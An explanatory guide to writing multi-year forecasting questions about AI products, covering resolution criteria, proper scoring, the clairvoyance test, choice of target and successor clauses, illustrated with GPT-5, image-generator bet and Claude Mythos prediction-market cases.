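# How to write multi-year forecasting questions about AI products and tools

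## What a forecasting question consists of, and why AI products are hard to ask about

A forecasting question asks for the probability of a future event, or an estimate of a future number or date, and includes written rules for deciding later which answer was right. Governments, companies and researchers use these questions to collect judgments about matters that cannot yet be settled with data, and to learn afterwards whose judgments were good.

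Forecasting questions need written rules because ordinary predictions are hard to prove wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and that a forecaster whose prediction hasn't come true can always answer that the event nearly happened or is still on its way. The paper reports on a competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2013. Five research programs gave probabilities on more than 200 questions about such things as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Zimbabwe. AI products are hard to ask about mainly because, unlike Brent crude, a product may have a different name, owner and abilities by the time the question comes due.

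### The parts of a question

One example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's yes-or-no question from 2023, *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*. OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT, and GPT-5 was its expected next model. The question was whether the general public would have GPT-5 that year.

That is the question's title, and the background follows it. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and its chief executive had denied that work on GPT-5 had begun. A reader can make a first estimate from this alone, because the previous gap between generations was 33 months and only nine months of the year remained. The final crowd forecast was 2%, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that year. Background helps forecasters but normally plays no part in the resolution, the official decision on how the question turned out. On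 the forecasting platform Metaculus, the resolution criteria take precedence if the background conflicts with them.

The resolution criteria are the rules that determine which outcomes count as which answer. Here OpenAI had to make a fifth-generation GPT available to anyone who wanted it, free or by paid subscription. A model released under another name would count only if it was the successor to GPT-4, not an update such as GPT-4.5. A rule like this, which covers renamed or later products, is a successor clause. The criteria omit the year, which appears only in the title. Readers were unlikely to misread it, but a deadline is safer in the rules. Polymarket, a market where people trade on outcomes for real money, tells its users that the title describes a market and the rules decide how it resolves.

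RAND's question has no fine print, which is where Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* put details that would clutter the criteria. It also lacks a resolution source, the publication or dataset that the resolver (whoever applies the criteria) will consult. A question about a public product launch can do without a source, since anyone could see whether GPT-5 was on sale, but a question about user numbers needs one. Manifold's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly active users in 2025?* therefore names official information from OpenAI as its main source, and also allows a consensus of analytics firms, regulatory disclosures or reputable media. Metaculus also asks question writers for a fallback in case the first source stops publishing.

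Every question also has three dates. Forecasting starts on the opening date and stops on the closing date. The resolution date is when the author expects the answer to be known, and on Metaculus it is often a non-binding guess. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) opened on February 27 and was due to close on November 29, but OpenAI announced the model in August and the question resolved Yes on August 8. The period the question covers is separate from these dates and has to be stated in the text, if possible with a time zone. Metaculus assumes Coordinated Universal Time if the author doesn't specify one.

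Contracts on real-money exchanges have the same parts under other names. For example, Kalshi, a US exchange for trading on events, includes a "payout criterion", a "source agency" and an "expiration date" in its contract terms.

### How scoring rewards an honest probability

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best average score only if they report the probability they believe. It does this by making the penalty for a confident mistake grow faster than the reward for a confident success.

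For a yes-or-no question, the main Metaculus score against chance is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores zero either way. Suppose a forecaster believes that a product has an 80% chance of launching. By the figures in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, an honest forecast of 80% gains 68 points if the product launches and loses 132 if it does not, so the expected score is 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or 28. Lowering the forecast to 70% reduces the expected score to 24, and raising it to 90% reduces it to 21. A forecast of 99% would gain 99 points from a launch but lose 564 without one, for an expected score of −34. The IARPA competition used another proper rule, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

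Forecasters are scored on how the resolver rules, so ambiguous wording affects their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that OpenAI will ship a new model in time, but sees a 25% chance that the resolver will call it an update and rule No. They should then forecast 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Anyone who reads that 60% as a view about OpenAI's plans will be misled, because doubt about the wording lowered it from 80%.

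### What a badly written question costs

Forecasters on Metaculus compete for scores and sometimes for prizes, and when a question goes wrong, the effort put into it is usually wasted. Administrators can cancel a question without scoring anyone in two ways. They resolve it as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, such as when reports conflict or the expected data never appeared. A question about OpenAI's users could be resolved this way if the company published no figures and outside estimates disagreed. They declare a question Annulled when the facts are clear but the question is not, typically because an assumption behind it failed. A question about the number of OpenAI's next model could be annulled if the company publicly stopped numbering its models. Until April 2023, Metaculus resolved both kinds as Ambiguous, so older questions marked that way may have failed for either reason.

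Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and the comparison fits when two careful readers interpret the criteria in different but equally reasonable ways. Cancelling such a question is milder than scoring it anyway. If it is scored, one of them gets a poor score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will have mixed answers to two different questions.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%. For the same paper, AI agents wrote 1,499 questions, all due to resolve within about three months, and an expert forecaster checked 100 of them by hand. Three needed annulling because data were missing. A US government shutdown had halted one data collection, and in the other two cases the permitted sources did not publish the required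 figure. Three cases are few, but these questions ran for only a few months, and a source has far more time to disappear over a three-year question.

When a question resolves on Polymarket, a real-money market, each winning token pays $1 and each losing token becomes worthless, so the interpretation of a disputed phrase determines which traders are paid. Under an amendment to its Rule 6.3, Kalshi sets a fair payout for both sides when missing data or some other contingency leaves the outcome undetermined. Even a rule written in advance can provoke a backlash. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes a market with about $21.7 million in trading volume that Kalshi halted on February 28, 2026. Kalshi settled it at the last price before a death, citing an exception already in the market's rules. After the backlash, Kalshi moved within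 days to write the exception into its general rulebook.

Manifold runs on play money, so question writers there can be less strict. In *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, the question writer promised that, if no clear result arrived in time, the market would resolve to the writer's own degree of belief that an existing AI system could do it. Few people would stake real savings on such a rule. The ChatGPT question above had 13 days left when its writer specified, on December 18, 2025, that robots did not count as users. A trader who had assumed otherwise lost only play money, but the market's price had for months reflected a slightly different question, which is equally harmful on any platform.

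An expert panel may have no money or score at stake, so bad wording does the panelists little harm but can mislead people who read the results. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere reports a colleague's recollection of at least five different working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). If each expert picks one without saying so, the panel's median forecast doesn't correspond to any single definition. Traders who disagree about a phrase tend to find out when the market resolves, but panelists asked about a distant year may never find out. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a partial remedy for slow feedback by also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments, but this too works only if they all read the question the same way.

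### The clairvoyance test

You can quickly catch bad wording in a question, before anyone forecasts on it, by imagining that you hand it to a clairvoyant. The test is whether this person could look into the future and say definitively if the criteria had been met. The idea comes from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard later described the clairvoyant as someone who knows every event and every measurable quantity perfectly, past and future, but has no judgment. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the team that won the IARPA competition, made the test a standard for forecasting questions. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) says that a question passes if it resolves within a set time and leaves little room for debate about who was right.

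The words "no judgment" matter most, as RAND's question shows. A clairvoyant who can see every price list and release note that OpenAI will ever issue could easily say whether anyone could subscribe to a model called GPT-5 by December 31. But if the model had some other name, the clairvoyant would have to ask what the author meant by "the successor to GPT-4, as opposed to an update", because no measurement separates a successor from an update. So the question passes only if OpenAI keeps to its naming habit, even though the author added the clause for the case where it doesn't.

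Metaculus gives a worse example from AI: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The clairvoyant could not answer this, because there is no way to tell one AI goal from another or even to say what would count as a goal. The guidelines suggest replacing it with several specific questions that can each be checked.

Tetlock described a tradeoff between rigor and relevance in forecasting questions. Policymakers care about whether the Eurozone is stable, but the question that resolves cleanly is about Spanish bond yields. In AI, the equivalent risk is writing a question about a version number that resolves cleanly but that nobody cares about by then.

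A question can also pass the test and still be impractical to resolve, because a clairvoyant sees everything while a real resolver has a web browser and limited time. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Bosse and colleagues found that careful resolution by hand, even with AI help, took 13 minutes on average. That leaves little time to work out what a discontinued product could once do.

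### What can change under a multi-year question

Precise definitions help, but they also become outdated. A list of today's "leading labs" may miss a newcomer, so Sempere's group defined a leading lab by the size of its recent training runs relative to the largest ever. That definition works only if someone keeps publishing the sizes of training runs, and Sempere warned that the data might not be available later.

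The spans involved are long by the industry's standards. H559 (2023), in *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?*, opened a question on Metaculus in March 2023 that was to stay open until May 2026; it resolved after almost 29 months. Over a period like that, five things can shift while the text of the question stays the same:

- The name: the company may rename the product, merge it into another or skip the version number that everyone expected.
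- The product's abilities: updates arrive under an unchanged name, until the tool does work that its earlier version could not.
- Who may use it: a government or the company can restrict access, as when US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw a model, an episode that prompted Manifold's *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release*.
- The company: after xAI merged with SpaceX, an author on Manifold had to decide whether a SpaceX stock listing would count as xAI's.
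- The yardstick: a leaderboard may close or change its method, or the best systems may all come so near a test's maximum that it no longer separates them, a state known as saturation.

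## Choosing what to ask about: a named product, an ability, a leading group or a level of use

The writer has to decide what the question is about before drafting any rules. The simplest target is a named product, such as ChatGPT. Another is an ability, which the writer describes with a functional definition that states what a system must do, regardless of its name or maker. A relative term such as "leading lab" or "best available model" refers to whichever lab or model holds that position when the question comes due. The writer can also ask about the use of a whole category, such as the share of adults who use any AI chatbot. These targets fail in different ways over several years, and they suit different decisions.

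### One question in four forms

Suppose a state health department runs a phone line on which nurses answer everyday medical questions, and has to decide whether to fund it beyond 2029. Officials there want to know whether AI chatbots will be able to take over the job. They could write 100 test cases, keep them secret and have three doctors grade the chatbots' answers. They could then ask any of these:

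- A named product: "On December 1, 2029, will the free version of ChatGPT give safe advice on at least 95 of the 100 cases?" This is useful if the department means to send callers to ChatGPT. But a low forecast might only reflect the chance that OpenAI ends the free version, and the question ignores rivals.
- An ability: "On December 1, 2029, will any AI system that US adults can use free of charge give safe advice on at least 95 of the 100 cases?" No rename or merger can spoil this, but a Yes might rest on a system that hardly any callers have heard of.
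- A leading group: "On December 1, 2029, will the AI chatbot with the most US users give safe advice on at least 95 of the 100 cases?" This follows callers if they move to another product. It needs a survey to identify the chatbot, and a rising forecast could mean better chatbots or just a new market leader.
- A level of use: "In the last Pew Research Center survey on the subject before December 1, 2029, will at least 40% of US adults report using chatbots for medical advice?" The answer would help the department estimate how many people will still call, but wouldn't show whether the chatbots' advice is safe.

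*Americans and AI 2026*, a report from the US polling organization Pew (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), puts the share of people using chatbots for medical advice at a quarter or less. The department can safely close the line only if people use chatbots and get good advice from them. It therefore needs the question about use and one of the others, preferably the one about the most popular chatbot.

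### Named products

A question about a named product is useful for a decision about that product, such as whether to sign a three-year contract for it. Questions of this kind are also the easiest to check. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned, asks how many European countries would have a ban on ChatGPT or GPT-4 on January 1, 2025. A resolver could answer that from news reports.

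That question names both a service, ChatGPT, and a single generation of model, GPT-4. OpenAI has kept the ChatGPT name while replacing the models behind it, so a writer who has to name something should usually name the service. The question will still need a successor clause.

An old version of a product can still serve as a yardstick. One question on the same list is how long an open-source model will take to match GPT-4's result on MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects. GPT-4's published score stays the same, so the question makes sense even if nobody uses GPT-4 any more.

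### An ability: the three-year bet on image generators

A functional definition has to be clear enough that two people looking at the same output will agree on whether it passes. A bet between the blogger Scott Alexander and a commenter using the name Vitor shows that this is hard even for a picture of a cat in a hat.

In June 2022, OpenAI's recently released image generator, DALL-E 2, made attractive pictures but muddled complex instructions. If asked for an astronaut and a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The missing skill, which researchers call compositionality, is combining the parts of a description in the right relations. Vitor thought this would take a real understanding of the world. Alexander, in *My Bet*, argued from past experience that a bigger model would probably be enough. GPT-2, an early language model, had failed nine prompts by the cognitive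 scientist Gary Marcus, and a later version of GPT-3 got between five and seven of them right.

Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the full terms. On June 1, 2025, the two would take the best image generator that either could get access to, with Alexander choosing which, and give it five prompts:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
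- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- as digital art, a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The loser would pay $100, and the writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

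Allowing ten attempts per prompt makes the bet much easier to win. Suppose a generator gets any given image right one time in ten, independently of the others. It has a 65% chance of at least one success on each prompt, which gives it a 77% chance of winning the bet. If only the first image for each prompt counted, its chance of winning would be under 1%. The same prompts can therefore test for occasional success or for reliability, and a question writer has to decide which to test.

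In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory after judging that Google's Imagen got three of five prompts right, Google's PARTI two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion none. PARTI got a third prompt right, but only in its eleventh image. Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander replaced them with robots, which the original terms did not mention, and accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He also claimed the win early, although the terms described a single test on June 1, 2025. A writer who wants an early success to count should write "by" a date instead of "on" it.

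Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge each Imagen picture. Nine accepted one of the cat pictures. The raters split evenly on the best llama picture, partly because the object near the llama's tail looked like a globe. None thought the robot looked like a farmer. Some noticed that the cat prompt could mean that either the man or the cat is wearing the hat. Surge concluded that only the cat prompt had clearly passed, and Alexander withdrew the claim.

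Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, objected that five prompts were too few, that ten attempts were too generous, and that Alexander had tried several models and reported the best. Marcus preferred Winoground, a set of 1,600 items on which none of the models its makers tested did much better than chance, while humans scored about 90%. But Winoground tests whether a system can match captions to pictures, not whether it can draw the pictures. Trying several models is also fair if the question is whether any system can do something. Marcus' objections are much stronger against treating a win as proof of a general skill.

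Metaculus turned the bet into a forecasting question, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), whose outcome depended on whether Edwin Chen of Surge was satisfied. Metaculus shows a community forecast of 90%, and Alexander gives 62% for prediction markets. The question resolved No. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen (2024) gave DALL-E 3 two out of five and Midjourney zero. In one near miss, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut, and many of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how much image generators would improve.

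By late 2024 the score depended on which pictures were graded and who graded them. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave that model four out of five, using only four images per prompt, while Alexander gave three out of five to another set of Imagen 3 pictures. On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT's 4o model, which got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, after deciding the ball was red enough allowing for the picture's yellow tint.

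Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted the result but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them. Marcus also found new prompts that 4o failed. It got one of them, a stage with a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a bicycle without wheels, wrong four times in a row. But 4o correctly drew another of his new scenes, which was closer in difficulty to the originals, and that weakens the suspicion about training. A question writer can avoid this argument by publishing a few sample prompts and keeping the real ones secret until the test.

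An important strength of the bet as a three-year question was that it named no product, so it didn't matter that better generators had long since overtaken DALL-E 2.

### A leading group

Relative terms suit questions about a changing set of companies, such as which ones a new law should cover. Sempere counts a lab as leading if, in the last two years, it has done a training run (the computation that produces a model) at least a hundredth the size of the largest ever at the time.

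This definition adds new labs quickly but is slow to drop declining ones. For example, suppose the largest run so far used 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and a new company completes one of 2 × 10²⁵. That is 2% of the record, so the company immediately counts as a leading lab. If a rival then raises the record tenfold, the company's run is only 0.2% of the new record. The company still counts until the two years are over, because its run is compared with the record at the time it was completed.

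The wide margin also lets the definition work with rough data. Sempere points out that people disagree about whether a combined multiplication and addition counts as one operation or two. The choice could double a lab's figure, but it would change the answer only for labs near the threshold. But a lab with 1% of the record may be far from what a policymaker means by "leading". The definition could also exclude a lab that built an excellent model with unusually little computing power.

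*AI safety forecasting questions*, which uses the same definition, suggests a "resolution council" that would give its best estimate of quantities like the size of the largest training run. A writer can use this idea in case companies stop publishing the sizes of their runs. The question can then still be resolved, but forecasters have to predict the council's opinion, much as they had to predict Chen's.

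"Best available model" also needs a careful definition. Alexander's bet let one side choose the model, which was reasonable because any success would have proved the point. For most questions, the criteria have to state what the model must be best at, according to whom, and who must be able to use it.

### Shared definitions: the AI Forecasting Dictionary

Writing definitions like these takes time, and most writers start from nothing. The *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) was an attempt to share the work. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber's company, Parallel, created it with Metaculus users and with funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Writers would tag terms from the dictionary with the version number, so that the editors could improve a definition without changing the meaning of questions already open.

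Each entry has a name and a definition, followed by examples and non-examples. Parallel discouraged contributors from leaving out the examples because that makes resolution harder. In the image bet, Surge's raters disagreed about whether a bell on the llama's rump counted as a bell on its tail. A one-line example or non-example would have settled the disagreement.

Parallel's *Open Problems* lists problems the dictionary had not solved, including how to handle big, vague words such as "AGI". The editors considered numbering the meanings, choosing one, replacing the word with narrower terms, or arranging definitions in a tree where specific ones inherit from general ones.

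Another problem was definitions with adjustable numbers. The editors' example is "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a computer system that outperforms the median-skilled employee in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times an employee's cost. Changing any of these numbers changes the question. If an employee costs $50,000 a year, the system could cost $500 million a year and still qualify. Such a system would be a scientific landmark but of no use to an employer planning its hiring. The editors considered fixing the numbers or leaving them as variables for each writer to fill in. Letting writers choose is better for a multi-year question because it forces them to think about which cost or share of occupations matters to their readers.

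The editors also hadn't settled how to store the dictionary, which was then a simple text file. The latest release is version 0.3.0, yet Parallel's sample questions have tags for versions 1.0.4 and 2. A writer who borrows a definition should therefore paste its full text into the question, so the question doesn't depend on someone else maintaining a website.

### Use of a whole category

Surveys can show how much difference it makes to ask about a category instead of a product. Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* (2026) covers one product, and Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) covers them all:

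| Share of US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| Use any AI chatbot | – | 33% | – | 49% |

In February 2026 the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT was only five points below the share who had used any chatbot, so roughly nine in ten chatbot users had used ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) puts Google's Gemini second at 24%. From these numbers alone, a writer might conclude that it hardly matters whether a question asks about ChatGPT or about chatbots in general.

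Figures from another polling firm, Edison Research, suggest that the choice between naming one product and asking about any AI platform may soon matter a lot. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports that the share of adults who had used any AI platform in the past week rose from 52% in February 2026 to 65% in May. ChatGPT use rose by seven points, to 43%, and Gemini use by 13, to 38%, so a question about ChatGPT alone would have missed much of the growth. Part of the overall rise may have come from Edison adding Meta AI to its list of products in March. In May, 14% of adults reported using Meta AI, though most of them probably used other chatbots too.

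A question about a category of products still works if one product disappears, but the answer depends heavily on the survey's wording. In February 2026 interviews, Edison found that 52% of respondents had used a chatbot in the past week, while Pew found that 49% had ever used one. Taken literally, these results can't both be right, since anyone who used a chatbot in the past week has used one at some point. The difference is small enough that it could be partly chance, but a question with a 50% threshold would have resolved differently depending on which survey it used.

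Pew also changed its questions in 2026. It had previously asked about ChatGPT and chatbots only among people who had heard at least a little about them, and the ChatGPT question now covers other chatbots too. These changes could explain part of the rise from 34% to 44%. A writer should quote the survey question in the criteria and say how the forecasting question resolves if the pollster rewords it.

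It also matters what the category includes. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results, more than use chatbots. If chatbots and search engines merge further, people may not know which they are using. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) avoids products by asking how often people use AI for personal activities. The share answering "never" fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. That wording could stay the same for a decade, but each respondent decides what counts as AI. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

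The number of users also doesn't show how much they use a product. PPC Land points out that Gemini's weekly reach is close to ChatGPT's, but in Similarweb's figures from January 2026, ChatGPT had around 65% of worldwide traffic to AI websites and Gemini had 22%. The traffic figures would be more useful to a company planning data centers, and the survey figures on weekly reach would be more useful to the health department.

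### Precision against relevance

Sempere argues that forecasts are most valuable when someone commissions them for a specific decision, and that AI questions have mostly aimed at a general understanding of the field. The ratings in *AI safety forecasting questions* show why question writers move away from the most important topics. The question about European bans on ChatGPT is easy to resolve but is rated only medium in importance. The top rating goes to the share of human labor that AI will automate. To measure that, a resolver would have to compare the hours people worked in 2023 with the hours needed to produce the same output, or a close substitute, years later. This might take a small research project, according to the list.

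Several narrow questions can together cover a broad subject, but a writer who has room for only one should start from the decision it will inform. The health department, for example, should write down what result would lead it to close the phone line, then find the most checkable question that still captures that result. The question may still be somewhat vague, but this is a smaller problem than asking a precise question about a product that is later forgotten, because a judge can still settle unclear cases, as Gwern did with the color of the basketball, while no one can make the forgotten product relevant to the decision again.

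## Naming a product that does not exist yet

Questions that name a product often name one its maker hasn't announced, so the writer has to guess what it will be called. If the guess is wrong, the answer depends on the successor clause. The criteria also need to define "release", because companies now give different people access to the same model at different times. In June 2026, both Polymarket and Kalshi had markets on whether Anthropic would release a model known as Mythos. After the same launch, one of Polymarket's markets resolved Yes and Kalshi's resolved No.

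### The GPT-5 rule

Polymarket ran a series of markets on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by a given date. One had a deadline of June 30, 2025, and Polymarket Explorer has a copy of its rules. A product counted if it was explicitly named GPT-5, and the name "ChatGPT-5o" would also have counted. A product with another name counted if it was "recognized as a successor to GPT-4", with a step up similar to that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 and similar products didn't count.

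OpenAI released several models before GPT-5, and they make a good test of this wording:

| Release | What it was | Does it count as GPT-5? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | A faster model that also handled speech and images | No, it kept the number 4 |
| o1, previewed September 2024 | The first of the "o-series" reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering | Unclear |
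| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | OpenAI's largest model at that time | No, the rule excludes it by name |
| o3, April 2025 | A stronger reasoning model | Unclear |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The expected model under the expected name | Yes |

The o-series is hard to classify. OpenAI restarted its numbering at 1 because it considered o1 a new level of ability, and reported that its new reasoning model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o. Someone who defines a successor by a large jump in ability could reasonably count o1 as one. But OpenAI kept GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model and still described GPT-5 as a future model, which suggests that the o-series was a separate line.

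Traders agreed with the second view. The last trades in the June 30 market were at 99.6 cents or more for No, although o3 had been out for over two months. OpenAI then launched GPT-5 on August 7, three days before the deadline of another market, where people had traded about $3 million by Polymarket Explorer's count. Because the name matched, nobody had to decide what counted as a successor.

Polymarket's successor clause is vague in two ways. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in its number, size and abilities, and the rule doesn't specify which of these differences the next step had to resemble. GPT-4.5 probably came closest to matching that step in size, yet the rule excluded it. The rule also doesn't specify who has to recognize the successor. An older version, from a 2024 market archived on the site Orrery, required the product to be a successor "in the way that GPT-4 was a successor to GPT-3",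 which left the comparison to the resolver. The later wording is better because a resolver can look up what OpenAI and the press have called a model, but it would be better still to specify that only OpenAI's description counts.

Without the exclusion of GPT-4.5, traders would have argued in February 2025 about whether a half-step in version number was enough to count. But Polymarket's rule didn't cover the case where OpenAI itself presented GPT-4.5 as the successor to GPT-4. A question writer can address both problems by listing the near misses that already seem likely and stating that the exclusion takes precedence if a product also fits the successor clause.

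### Version numbers: a range or a minimum

Polymarket's later rule for GPT-5.6 also counts GPT-5.7 but excludes GPT-6. Counting GPT-5.7 is sensible, since a company that skips a number has still released what the question was about. Excluding GPT-6 is harder to defend over a long period. If OpenAI progresses faster than expected and goes straight from 5.5 to 6, the question resolves No, and a reader who sees only the answer may think progress was slow.

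An upper limit on the version number makes sense when the question is about a company's release schedule over the next few weeks. A supplier that has to test its software against each minor version wants to know whether GPT-5.6 is coming, and testing against GPT-6 would be a separate job. For a question that runs three years, a minimum version with no upper limit is safer. *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?*, a prediction market page in the Solflare crypto wallet, has a contract of this kind. The contract covers "a model called Claude 5 or greater", so Claude 6 would count too.

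A minimum version number still depends on the company keeping the same numbering for its models. This became a problem with Anthropic's next model.

### Claude 5 and Claude Mythos

Polymarket opened its Claude 5 market on August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI launched GPT-5. The rule, given in BetaPoly's *Claude 5 released by…?*, is nearly the GPT-5 text with the names changed. A product had to be explicitly named Claude 5 or be recognized as a successor to Claude 4, as Claude 3 was to Claude 2. Claude 4.5 didn't count.

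The copied text didn't suit Anthropic's product names. Since the third generation, Anthropic had sold its models in sizes called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest. It had no product called simply "Claude 3" or "Claude 4", so it was unlikely to release a "Claude 5". The rule gave "Claude 5.0" as an example of an acceptable name but didn't mention the more likely "Claude Opus 5". It also left open whether a small, cheap Haiku model would be enough to start the new generation.

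The first deadline in Polymarket's *Claude 5 released by…?*, the end of 2025, passed without a Claude 5, and Polymarket added later ones. In May 2026, its traders put the chance of a release at 6% by the end of that month, 18% by the end of June and 81% by the end of September.

On March 26, 2026, a data leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos, which the company described as its most capable yet. Polymarket opened markets on its release, and Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?* gives the rule as of May. A model counted if it was named Claude Mythos, with or without a number, or if Anthropic or a consensus of credible reporting confirmed that it was the model from the leak. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models counted only with that confirmation.

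This is a good successor clause for a short question. It accounts for leaked names that may be working titles by tying the question to the model itself. But it doesn't specify how much the model can change before release. Companies keep training and adjusting a model after testers first see it, so a later version may have the same name as the leaked model but be a different model.

On June 9, Anthropic launched one model under two names, and the public version wasn't called Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the public version, Claude Fable 5, has guardrails that block certain requests about cybersecurity and biology. Another model, Opus 4.8, answers those instead. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without some of the safeguards, and Octagon (2026), a site that analyzes prediction markets, reports that only a small group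 of vetted partners could use it.

Under the rule from May, Fable 5 failed the name test, so it could count only if it was the leaked model. Bloomberg called Fable 5 "a version of Mythos" but also called Mythos 5 a new version, so a strict reader could say neither was the model from March. A looser reader could say the public now had Mythos with some restrictions.

Polymarket's market on a release by June 9 avoided the problem with wider wording. According to Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026), the market counted any model with "Mythos" in its official name and any that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" or similar. Fable 5 met this rule, and the market resolved Yes. The headline of Nolan's (2026) Fortune story, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, uses the same term.

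The timing suggests that Polymarket wrote the wider rule for newly added markets and did not change the older ones. The price history of the June 9 market starts at midnight in New York that day, about 13 hours before the news of the launch. Polymarket Explorer's copy of the older June 15 market, made a few hours after the launch, still has the wording from May. Traders in that market were nevertheless paying 99.9 cents for Yes. The price had been 11 cents on May 30, according to Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 15, 2026?* (2026).

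Anything released by June 9 has also been released by June 15, so a Yes on the earlier date should guarantee a Yes on the later one. But the two questions had different rules, even though they looked like part of one series, so a strict resolver could have ruled Yes for June 9 and No for June 15. A writer who improves the wording partway through a series should start a new series under a different title.

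### The same launch on Kalshi

Kalshi's contract required Anthropic to release "a model called Mythos" to the public and had no successor clause. Octagon's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* (2026) shows the price for a release before June 15 falling from 61% to 1% on the day Fable 5 launched. Some traders complained that Fable 5 was Mythos in all but name, while others pointed to the contract's wording. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reports that the contract settled No for June 15 and the three later dates, up to September 1.

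This is how the main markets stood after the launch:

| Market | What had to be released | Outcome or price |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, Mythos by June 9 | A model with "Mythos" in its name or officially "Mythos-class" | Resolved Yes |
| Polymarket, Mythos by June 15 | A model named Claude Mythos or confirmed as the leaked one | 99.9 cents for Yes |
| Polymarket, Claude 5 by June 30 | A model named Claude 5 or recognized as the successor to Claude 4 | 100% for Yes |
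| Kalshi, Mythos before June 15 | A model called Mythos | Settled No |
| Manifold, Claude Fable by June 17 | A model named Claude Fable | Resolved Yes |

That evening, the odds of a Mythos release by mid-June were 99.9% on one site and 1% on the other. Both prices were sensible forecasts of how a resolver would apply the rules.

The more useful answer depends on the decision. A software company that wanted the strongest available coding model could buy something close to Mythos, so Yes was the right answer for it. A Yes would have misled a bank worried about criminals using Mythos to find weaknesses in its systems, since the public version blocked that work. Kalshi's No suited the bank only by luck. If Anthropic had called the public version "Mythos Lite", Kalshi's contract would have resolved to Yes, even though the bank would have been no less safe. The bank should ask about a model that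 the public can use for cybersecurity tasks, whatever its name.

Kalshi's other contract, on the next model of this class, had a better clause. It counted any model in Anthropic's Mythos tier, "including models branded 'Mythos' or 'Fable'", and excluded Fable 5 because it was already out. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to subscribers and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organizations. This contract settled as Yes that afternoon, while the one on "a model called Mythos" stayed open.

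Hari's figures for the contract that stayed open show how much a name can distort a forecast. Suppose there is an 85% chance that Anthropic ships another model of this class by the end of the year, and a 25% chance that a public launch carries the Mythos name. The chance of a Yes is then 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, with most of the doubt coming from the name. If the contract also had a successor clause, and there were an 80% chance that a resolver would accept a model with another name, the chance of a Yes would be 0.85 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8), or about 72%, much closer to the chance of a launch.

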